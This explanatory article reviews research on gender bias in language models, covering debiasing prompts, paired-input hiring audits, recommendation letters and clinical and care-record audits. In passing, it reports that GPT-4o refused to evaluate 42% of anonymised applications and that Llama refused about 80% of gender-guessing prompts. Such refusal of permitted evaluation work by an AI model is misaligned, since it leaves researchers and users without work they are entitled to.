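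A correlation near 1 means that the model still links the same occupations with the same genders, though the bias may be weaker. When the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, the average selection bias, ignoring its direction, fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 in the larger Llama and from 36.9 to 27.8 in the smaller one, but barely changed in Falcon, from 29.5 to 28.2. (The published multiple-choice figures for Mistral are identical to those for the smaller Llama in every column, which looks like a copying error.) Most of the remaining bias was in sentences where it is unclear which worker the pronoun refers to. Where this was clear, the larger Llama's bias was only 2.7 points.

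Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure and one set of sentences because they suspected that mismatched measures had hidden the transfer of bias in earlier work. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also makes a high correlation likely. The model's parameters, the sentences and the occupations are the same before and after prompting, so the experiment comes close to asking one model the same question in two formats. The researchers make no causal claim. Their result shows that a prompt does not remove the model's stereotypes about occupations, but it does not show whether a low score on WinoBias would predict fair treatment in another task.

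### Debiasing by prompt and by training

Even if a model keeps its bias under an ordinary prompt, a better prompt might reduce it. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tried prompts that asked for gender equality and prompts that asked for misogyny. In the smaller Llama, the equality prompts lowered the average bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points, and the misogyny prompts raised it to 32.8. Across the four models, the correlation between prompted and original bias never fell below 0.92.

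The 2025 version compared more elaborate methods. The table gives results for the smaller Llama without solved examples.

| Prompt | Average selection bias, in points | Correlation with bias before prompting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Request to promote gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Self-debiasing by explaining stereotypes | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
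| Assigned role, then self-reflection | 28.6 | 0.96 | 93.8% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the real terms | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Statement that most workers in each job are of the less expected gender | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |
| Statement that all of them are | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |

Asking the model to reflect on stereotypes slightly increased its bias. Placeholders worked far better but lowered accuracy by more than four points. The last two prompts told the model, for example, that most or all drummers are women. The negative correlations show that these prompts partly reversed the model's stereotypes, so some of the remaining bias ran in the opposite direction. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, which suggests that the content of the statements mattered. Even so, an employer could hardly use a prompt that gives false information about who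 does which job.

None of these methods worked reliably in other models. With placeholders, the correlation was still 0.88 in the larger Llama, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. The statement about all workers changed the correlation to −0.80 in the larger Llama, a strong reversal, but left it at 0.87 in Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. Four models are too few to establish this. The placeholders also worked better in the smaller Llama than in the larger one, even though the larger one has the higher reasoning score.

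Adding solved examples to the prompt can also reduce bias. The smaller Llama's average bias fell to 15.1 points when it was given 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, chosen mostly from the occupations where it was most biased. The remaining bias still had a correlation above 0.9 with the original bias, so the bias weakened but kept much the same pattern.

The same study allows a rough comparison with training. Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow requests, and developers may include examples meant to reduce bias. The figures below are average selection bias in points.

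| Model | Base model, continuing a text | Same base model, multiple choice | After instruction tuning, continuing a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 | 29.1 | 34.1 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 | 23.8 | 29.5 |

In both models, changing the format of the question reduced the measured bias more than instruction tuning did, possibly because the multiple-choice version lets the model answer "Unknown". Tuning barely changed the pattern across occupations, which had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the pattern before tuning. Gadhia and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 3's stories, where post-training added female characters but kept the pattern across jobs. Neither case is a fair test of training as a debiasing method, because reducing gender bias was at most one of many aims of that training. But both show that general-purpose training can change the amount of bias while leaving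 the stereotypes in place.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and matched measures

The studies of fine-tuned and prompted models reach opposite conclusions about bias transfer. Steed and colleagues and Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of labelled biographies and used different measures of bias before and after. Sivakumar and colleagues prompted models without changing their parameters and used the same measure throughout. Either the fine-tuning or the change of measure could explain much of the disagreement. The fine-tuned models, RoBERTa and BERT, are also far smaller than Llama and fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

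Some of the results suggest that fine-tuning itself matters. Steed and colleagues used the same 28 occupations in both of their measures, though the methods differed. Even a model with no pre-training ended up with nearly the same gaps in the task as the pre-trained models. A mismatch between measures cannot explain that similarity, because both sets of gaps were measured on the task. Van der Wal and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning, found that a change to the word vectors persisted. This pattern makes sense if fine-tuning data contain enough examples for the model to learn the associations again, while a prompt contains few or none.

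But fine-tuning does not always overwrite what a model learned earlier. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of certain social groups from the data for the toxicity task. A model without pre-training then lost its old pattern of bias entirely. The pre-trained model kept it, with a correlation of 0.93, and still classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic, which it could only have learned in pre-training. A developer whose task data rarely mention a group should therefore expect the pre-trained model's associations with that group to remain after fine-tuning.

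A direct test would separately fine-tune and prompt the same model for the same task, and measure bias the same way in both cases. It would also need a debiased version of the model, because a correlation between a model's bias before and after it is adapted to a task cannot show that debiasing it beforehand would reduce the bias afterwards. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend fairer pre-trained models as the most direct remedy for bias in prompted models, but they did not debias a pre-trained model and then prompt it.

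## Audits of language models in hiring

Papers on debiasing have long cited hiring as an area where biased software could do harm. Since 2023, researchers have tested this directly by asking language models to judge job applications. Most use a paired-input audit, in which they submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's gender.

Audits of language models in hiring use a method from economics. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). In an audit of a language model, the model assesses the résumés in place of an employer.

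### How a paired-input audit works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher takes a résumé and a job advertisement and removes anything in the résumé that reveals gender.
2. They make a male and a female version that differ only in the first name, a pronoun or a line stating the applicant's gender.
3. They ask the model to score each version separately or to answer yes or no. Alternatively, they show it two different résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and ask it to choose. They then swap the names and ask again, so that each name appears once on each résumé and once in first place.
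4. They repeat this with many résumés, jobs and names, and compare the results for men and women.

For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs in which only the man gets a yes − pairs in which only the woman does) / all pairs

Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 48,048 pairs, each with one man and one woman. The model accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 923 pairs, or 1.92 percentage points, in favour of men.

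Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gender gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. The difference was not significant, yet the decision changed with the name in 7% of pairs. Names differ in more than gender, and the effects of these differences can cancel out across thousands of pairs, but not for a real applicant, who has only one name.

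The two versions are otherwise identical, so a difference in qualifications cannot explain the gap. The audit therefore measures the effect of the name or pronoun on one model, with one prompt and one set of résumés. It leaves out differences in how real men and women write about their work. In the Bias in Bios experiments, those differences helped classifiers treat men and women differently even without pronouns. Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool in 2018 because it was biased against women, and the clues to gender included the names of women's colleges, which would remain on a résumé if only the first name were changed.

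Comparing men with women can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés without names as a control. It reports that one Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with a name of either gender.

### Résumé retrieval

An employer with thousands of résumés may first narrow them down with a retrieval model, which turns the job advertisement and each résumé into vectors and ranks the résumés by their similarity to the advertisement. Wilson and Caliskan audited such models in 2024. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports that the audited models favoured names associated with White people and disadvantaged Black men. Résumé length and how common the name was also affected the selection.

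*Small Changes, Large Consequences* suggests that some of this may be general instability. Changing an applicant's gender or race altered the rankings, but edits unrelated to either could alter them about as much. An audit of a ranking system therefore needs a control that measures how far a harmless edit moves the ranking.

### Audits of chat models

Gao and colleagues used 6,007 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented applicants for each. They told 13 models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview. The table shows eight of the models, and a positive gap is in men's favour.

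| Model | Release | Share of applicants accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 35% | −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 45% | −0.03 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | +0.11 (not significant) |
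| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, mostly by less than one percentage point. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, and because it accepted few applicants, that gap made women roughly a quarter more likely than men to get an interview.

Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training reversed the bias after 2023. Their evidence for a change over time is thin, because GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023 and other audits of early models had different results. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that Claude 2.0 already favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that JobFair, a 2024 benchmark that uses real résumés, found GPT-3.5 biased against men in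 all three industries it covered.

Rozado had 22 models choose between two CVs for the same job, one from a woman and one from a man. Thirteen of these models had written the CVs and job descriptions, which covered 70 professions. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and each of the 22 significantly favoured women.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 had a significant preference for the first position, and the other preferred the second. Swapping the names kept this from distorting the gender result, but an employer who shows each pair only once would give one applicant an arbitrary advantage. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) notes that a growing number of researchers recommend comparing applicants directly because they consider such judgements more consistent than separate scores. Rozado's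 results show that direct comparison is prone to order bias, so an employer who uses it should at least run each comparison in both orders.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial jobs. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10, with women scoring 0.16 points higher on average. Four of the models favoured women significantly, while Llama 3.3 did not. The career histories remained American, so the study is a better test of Japanese names and prompts than of Japanese careers.

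In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found that most of the six open models they tested favoured men, although other audits have found a preference for women. They took 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job site and asked the models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", describing the two as equally qualified. The share of women among the candidates chosen ranged from 1.4% with Ministral to 87.3% with Gemma, and the models tended to choose men for construction and women for personal care.

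When each model's threshold was adjusted so that it chose women for half of the jobs, most models still chose women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was about 9% with Llama 3.1 and 57% with Ministral. Llama 3 instead chose women for the better-paid jobs. An employer who checked only the overall share of women chosen would miss these differences in pay.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 120 real résumés. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but most offered women less pay. The largest gap was for consulting jobs, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across industries, the gap was below three cents per dollar. The work comes from a 2024 thesis, so these models are now several generations old.

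### Why the results point in different directions

Two of these audits tested Llama 3.1 8B and found opposite results. The model slightly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' study but chose the woman for only 41% of the Indian advertisements in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's. This is likely due in part to how much the model was told. Gao and colleagues gave it an applicant's education and work history, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave it only the applicants' titles and the statement that they were equally qualified. Without other information to distinguish the applicants, the model may rely more on stereotypes about the job. The studies also covered different countries and jobs, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

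Rozado provides a cleaner comparison because the same models both chose between applicants and scored each CV separately. In the separate scores, they still rated women slightly higher, but the difference was negligible (0.09 standard deviations) and not significant for any single model. When a model has to choose between two similar applicants, a bias too small to change a score can decide the result. Marcuzzi and colleagues found the same difference between isolated questions and forced choices on bias benchmarks.

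How the application signals gender also matters. In Rozado's study, adding a line that stated the applicant's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. Gerszberg and colleagues found that two models produced pay gaps about twice as large when a neutral name came with pronouns as when the name itself suggested a gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi point out that names are a less precise signal of gender because they can also hint at social class.

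The type of system may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A retrieval model only compares texts, while post-training could teach a chat model to avoid discriminating against women and lead it to overcorrect. Tamkin and colleagues suggest overcorrection as one possible cause, but none of these audits compares the same model before and after post-training.

A preference for women complicates debiasing because many researchers designed their methods to correct bias against women. An instruction to support women's careers, for example, would widen the gap in a model that already favours them, and a test that measured only disadvantage to women would record this as a success. Gender-swapping and the removal of gender directions are safer in this respect because neither depends on which gender is at a disadvantage.

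Even those methods need more than one measurement. Lowering women's scores would not make a model fair if it prefers to hire women but offers them less pay. A model can also favour women on average and still follow stereotypes. The models in Rozado's study favoured women overall in every profession, but chose them more often in professions that employ more women (correlation 0.48).

### Anti-bias prompts in simple tests

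The easiest remedy for an employer is to tell the model not to discriminate. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested this instruction on the company's own model, Claude 2.0. They used a language model to write 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, then varied the age, race and gender of the person in each to produce 9,450 versions. Only two of the 70 concerned a job offer. The others ranged from loans and visas to going on a date.

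They calculated a discrimination score from the model's probability of saying yes, *p*:

score = average log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] for a group − the same average for the comparison group

The comparison group was 60-year-old white men. A score of 1 would mean that if these men had a 50% chance of a yes, the other group had a 73% chance. Without any anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disadvantaged people over 60.

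Several instructions removed most of these differences. One was a statement that discrimination was illegal. Another was a request to decide as if the personal details had been removed, with the explanation that they were there only because of a technical quirk. Either instruction reduced the average score across the groups to about 0.15, equivalent to a change from 50% to 54%. The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was not answering at random.

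Tamkin and colleagues warned that their paragraph-long descriptions were simpler than the résumés and other documents a real decision might involve. They did not consider a good result enough reason to use a model for high-stakes decisions.

### Anti-bias prompts in a realistic setting

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias prompts still work when the task is more like real recruitment. They used about 110 to 120 real information technology résumés, with versions of each for Black and White men and women. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which was Tamkin and colleagues' instruction containing the phrase "really really important".

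In the simple setting, the model received little besides the résumé. The realistic setting added a company's name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. For open models, the researchers also tried shifting the model's internal numbers, called activations, to a midpoint between their typical values for men and for women.

The table gives the difference in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, with Meta as the company. Positive figures favour women.

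| Model | Simple setting, in points | Realistic setting | Realistic setting with edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 4.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | not tested |

Most models treated male and female applicants almost equally in the simple setting, but not when context was added. GPT-4o had a gap even in the simple setting, so the instructions had not fully worked there either. The bias by race was generally larger and favoured Black applicants. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference to either bias.

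Every realistic condition in the study included an anti-bias instruction, so the study shows how much bias remained despite the instructions but not whether they reduced it. The added context also led the models to accept fewer applicants, which may explain part of the change in bias. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the threshold for a name to change the decision.

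The result is still relevant given that explanation, because employers usually reject most applicants. Karvonen and Marks also told models to accept only about the top 10% and to give brief reasons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then favoured women by 7.8 points on average. With one instruction, GPT-4o accepted the same résumés 12.6% of the time under women's names and 6.3% of the time under men's.

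The models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model's explanation for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her skills from government work were transferable. Its explanation for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, included his lack of experience at a modern technology company.

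### Whether changing the activations works better

Editing the activations reduced the gender gap in three of the four open models in the table. The fourth, Gemma-2 27B, had almost no gap before the edit. In a second realistic setting, with General Motors as the company and a demand for top applicants, the edit reduced gaps of 1.6 to 3.5 points to 1 point or less in all four models. The researchers had located the gender directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short invented descriptions, so the method worked on material quite different from the text used to set it up.

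Some failures don't show up in the averages. With one of the four instructions, the gap in Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points. That is a change from 8 to 12 decisions out of 222, which could be chance with so few résumés, but it shows why an employer would need to test the exact prompt it uses.

Editing also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the Meta setting rose from 54% to 67%. With one instruction, the rate rose from 48% to 72% for men and from 51% to 73% for women. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain a large increase for both men and women. The same model also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 points for the other three.

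The résumés weren't labelled with correct hiring decisions, so the study cannot show whether the edited models chose better applicants. It is still the strongest evidence in these audits that a debiasing method can keep working in a more realistic hiring task. An employer can use the method only with a model whose activations it can access, and commercial chatbots don't normally give customers that access.

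### Telling the model to ignore names or removing them

Later tests give little reason to rely on instructions alone. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models, in Japanese, to completely ignore the applicant's name and gender. The women's advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant change, and all five models still significantly favoured women. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

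Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to explain their decisions, to uphold diversity and fairness, or both. Neither request reduced bias consistently, and asking for explanations made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the study measured bias using the *p*-value, which reflects sample size as well as the size of the gap.

Removing the name looks far more effective. The gap almost disappeared when Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the name with a placeholder, though they acknowledge that this was bound to happen because the name was the only difference between the two versions. The result confirms that the models were reacting to the name, but it doesn't show that anonymous applications from real men and women would be treated equally.

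The same test showed that the scores were unstable. Although the male and female prompts were now identical and the models were on their most predictable setting, 17% of the pairs received different scores. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the applications that contained the placeholder.

### Reference and recommendation letters

Recommendation letters are harder to anonymise because someone else describes the applicant throughout. Language models can add to the problem when people use them to write these letters. In 2023, Wan and colleagues reported gender biases in generated reference letters, in a paper whose title contrasts Kelly, "a warm person", with Joseph, "a role model".

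*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,992 real letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each applicant's gender. With only the names removed, a small BERT-type model was right 99.9% of the time. The researchers then replaced all explicitly male words with female ones, so that every applicant became "she", and trained the classifiers again.

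The small model's accuracy fell to 63%. Always guessing "male" would have scored higher, because 69% of the letters were about men, though Alexander and colleagues call the model's result well above chance. On a fairer measure, the average of the shares of women and men it identified correctly, the model scored 57%. Guessing would score 50%, so the remaining wording did reveal gender, but only weakly.

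Words such as "delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" were associated with women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" with men. The researchers masked the most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives and retrained the classifiers. The small model's score on the fairer measure fell only from 57% to 56%. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, but its other scores show that it had begun to label almost everyone male, so the rise does not indicate better detection of gender.

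Masking therefore removed little of the signal the small model could use, and it left incomplete sentences that might be hard for a person to read. It can also hide achievements, such as military service or humanitarian work. Alexander and colleagues had no data on which applicants the programme accepted, so they could not test whether the gendered wording affected anyone's chances.

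## Audits of language models in health and social care

Researchers run paired-input audits on medical models much as they do in hiring, but they can't treat every difference between the two answers as bias. Deleting an applicant's gender removes nothing relevant to most jobs, whereas doctors often need to know a patient's sex because it affects which illnesses are possible and how likely each one is.

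### Justified and unjustified differences

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, left out lower abdominal pain when they chose cases for testing GPT-4, because the list of likely causes should differ between women and men. A woman's list might include an ectopic pregnancy, for example, but a man's should not. A model that gave both patients the same list would pass a paired-input audit, which checks whether the output changes when only the patient's gender is changed, but it could miss an emergency.

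One case the researchers kept produced a difference that is much harder to justify. The patient is short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder as more likely for women (average rank 7.5) than for men (8.6), although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

Anxiety disorders are more common in women, and the model's ranking might reflect that. Zack and colleagues still find the ranking troubling. They also found that GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for groups in which it is more common, which counts against that explanation. The difference would probably not have misled a doctor in this case, because GPT-4 ranked the embolism first for both women and men.

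Most audits deal with the problem by excluding conditions tied to one sex. Others have each case judged individually. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders looked at pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity, including traits other than gender, and decided that 91% of the answers should not differ. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked the models themselves whether the patient's gender was relevant to a diagnosis and, separately, whether it was necessary, since a fact can be useful without being essential.

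Excluding the difficult cases gives a cleaner test for unwarranted differences, but it leaves out cases where the answers should differ. *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases* looked for both unwarranted and missing differences when GPT-4 adapted heart-health information for men and for women. Four of the seven versions for men omitted erectile dysfunction, a warning sign of heart disease, even though the prompt asked for it. The model also added generalisations about "bottling up emotions", and three versions for women described women as more emotionally reactive.

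### Invented patients and diagnoses

Zack and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to invent patients with 18 conditions, 1,000 for each, as a teacher might for medical students. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference, making 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients female. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, it mostly invented men.

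The gender shares matched American figures only for prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of patient records generated by seven other models, found the same two exceptions among 20 diseases. These models seem to reproduce gender shares better for conditions that only one sex can have than for conditions that are more common in one.

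Zack and colleagues tried two prompts to reduce bias. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups had little effect. Asking it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women among patients with every disease. The second prompt would look successful to anyone who counted only the share of women, but it made the patients less realistic for some conditions.

Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4's diagnoses on 19 teaching cases, changing the patient's race and gender. Gender significantly affected the rank of the correct diagnosis in four of them. In a separate case about heart disease, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 58% of its answers for women and 71% for men. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

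Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, used real hospital notes on 50 heart and circulation patients rather than teaching cases. They made a male and a female version of each patient's notes, asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses, and compared the lists with the diagnosis at discharge. Accuracy differed significantly between versions in 11 of the 50 cases, and was worse for women in eight and better in three.

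| Correct diagnosis | Average rank for women | Average rank for men |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| One type of heart attack | 10.91 | 10.47 |
| Pulmonary embolism (one of two cases) | 1.42 | 1.98 |

A lower rank is better. The difference for aneurysm is large enough to matter, because a doctor who read only the first seven or eight suggestions could miss the diagnosis more often in women. The difference for coronary artery disease is statistically significant but far too small to notice. For heart attack, an average rank above 10 on a list of ten presumably means GPT-4o usually left out the correct diagnosis for both women and men, which is a more serious failure than the gap between them.

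In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic higher for women. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the average rank was 6.48 for women and 8.06 for men. Krieger and colleagues link this to a well-documented error by doctors, who sometimes mistake women's heart symptoms for anxiety.

Models don't always repeat the errors researchers expect from clinicians. Research suggests that clinicians overdiagnose depression in women and think of the typical anorexia patient as female. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, however, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 57% lower for women than for men, and the odds of a depression diagnosis were 50% lower. The format may explain part of this, because the models had to choose a single diagnosis and race strongly affected the choice.

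### Summaries of English care records

Local authorities in England allocate care to older people according to need, and social workers describe those needs in writing. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested what happens when a language model summarises these descriptions, using records from one London authority dated 2010 to 2020.

Rickman used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and write a gender-swapped version of each description. To make sure nothing else had changed, he kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each, apart from gendered words. He also removed texts that would not make sense after a swap or would describe a different situation, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. This left 617 pairs. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models then summarised both versions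 at six maximum lengths.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Gemma's showed the most. The table counts words in all of Gemma's summaries.

| Word or topic | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
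| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

Gemma often described a man directly but began a woman's summary by describing the document, with phrases such as "the text describes". It also more often presented women as coping "despite" their impairments. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, while the summary of the same record with the person described as a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis, so such differences arose mostly because the summaries of women left details out.

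Measuring only the feeling in the text could have wrongly suggested that Gemma was biased against men. Two programs that do this rated its summaries of men as more negative than those of women, but a blunt account of what is wrong helps someone who is being assessed for care. Rickman also had to discard a third program because it rated the original texts differently after he swapped the gender.

Zack and colleagues had expected summarising to be less prone to bias than diagnosis, and the results support this for Llama 3 but not for Gemma. Llama 3 may have had an advantage because it was summarising text it had already rewritten. The descriptions were also at most 500 words long, much shorter than a full care record.

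### How an altered output could affect care

These audits show that a patient's gender can change what a model writes. For this to change the patient's care, a member of staff has to read the output and make a different decision because of it. None of the studies followed the process that far. Krieger and colleagues note that they did not measure delays in treatment, and *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 audit of ten models, warns against treating its results as direct predictions of clinical errors.

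In Rickman's setting, a care manager might see one summary that mentions a man's "complex medical history" and another that says an otherwise identical woman lives in a town house. The manager could reasonably give the man priority. An in-person visit should correct some of that impression, though Rickman thinks expecting it to correct everything would be optimistic. Whether women would receive fewer hours of care is unknown.

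Having a professional check the output may not be enough. Zack and colleagues point out that clinicians may not recognise bias when seeing one patient at a time. Gemma's summary of a woman's hospital stay, for example, looks unremarkable until somebody compares it with the man's version. Krieger and colleagues add that people tend to trust a computer's suggestions too much, especially those that confirm their own biases.

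As in hiring, an audit that swaps only the gender can miss bias in the original wording. If a doctor plays down a woman's pain in a note, a model that summarises the note faithfully will pass the audit but still repeat the doctor's bias.

### Stereotypes in models adapted for medicine

Some developers train general models further on medical text, which might make them rely more on clinical facts and less on stereotypes. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) compared three medically trained models with general ones, using 958 notes from a French university hospital.

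Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people live and work, such as housing, occupation and alcohol use. Ngo and colleagues extracted these details from the notes and removed the grammatical signs of gender, so that a nurse became "infirmier/infirmière". They then asked nine models to guess the patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 means uncertain. The size of the bias score is

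√(average of (guess − 4)²)

and it has a plus sign if the guesses lean male and a minus sign if they lean female. If a model guesses 6, 6, 5 and 3 for four patients, the squared distances average 2.5 and the score is +1.58. A model that always answered "uncertain" would score 0.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 2.25 and the much larger Llama 3.3 scored 1.65, so both usually predicted male with some confidence. Most models associated manual workers with men, and clerical and service employees with women. Nine volunteers rated 100 of the notes and showed similar associations.

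The medically adapted models were biased in the same direction as the general models but had slightly higher bias scores. This is a good reason to retest a model after adapting it, but weak evidence that medical training increases bias. Two of the three adapted models were based on Llama 3, whereas the general model in the comparison was the later Llama 3.3, so the difference in version could explain a small gap. The results for occupations were also mixed, as one adapted model had stronger associations than Llama 3.3 and another had weaker ones.

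Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial but argue that it can still reveal a risk. In their example, a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male. They did not test whether models with higher scores make more such errors. The score also counts any confident guess as bias, even one that accurately reflects who does a particular job in France.

A brief test used a prompt that told models to ignore linguistic signs of gender. Qwen then answered "uncertain" every time, and Llama refused to answer in about 80% of cases. A model that declines to guess a patient's gender may still diagnose women and men differently, so this result is weak evidence of the prompt's value in a clinic.

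### Debiasing tested on clinical tasks

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, includes 16 studies that tested medical models for gender bias, and nearly all found it. Trials that apply a remedy to a clinical task and report both bias and accuracy are harder to find than such audits.

*A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* describes two earlier attempts to reduce bias. In one, adding altered clinical notes to the training data reduced a classifier's gender bias without making it less accurate. In the other, adversarial training only partly reduced the gaps between groups in Clinical BERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes. Two trials from 2026, one in emergency triage and one in radiology, tried to reduce bias in newer models by changing the prompt.

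For the triage trial in *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of short cases from the records of a Boston hospital, gave the patients invented names, and changed only the name and gender within each pair. Five models rated every case under four prompts, using the five-level scale common in United States emergency departments, which runs from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for the least urgent.

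The table shows three of the prompts. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did, so a figure above 1 means that women did worse. Agreement measures how closely the model's triage levels match the hospital's. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance, and large errors lower it more than small ones.

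| Model | Prompt | Pairs with different levels | Ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| | Told to ignore demographics | 11.7% | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| | Name, age and gender removed | 0.5% | 1.22 | 0.58 |
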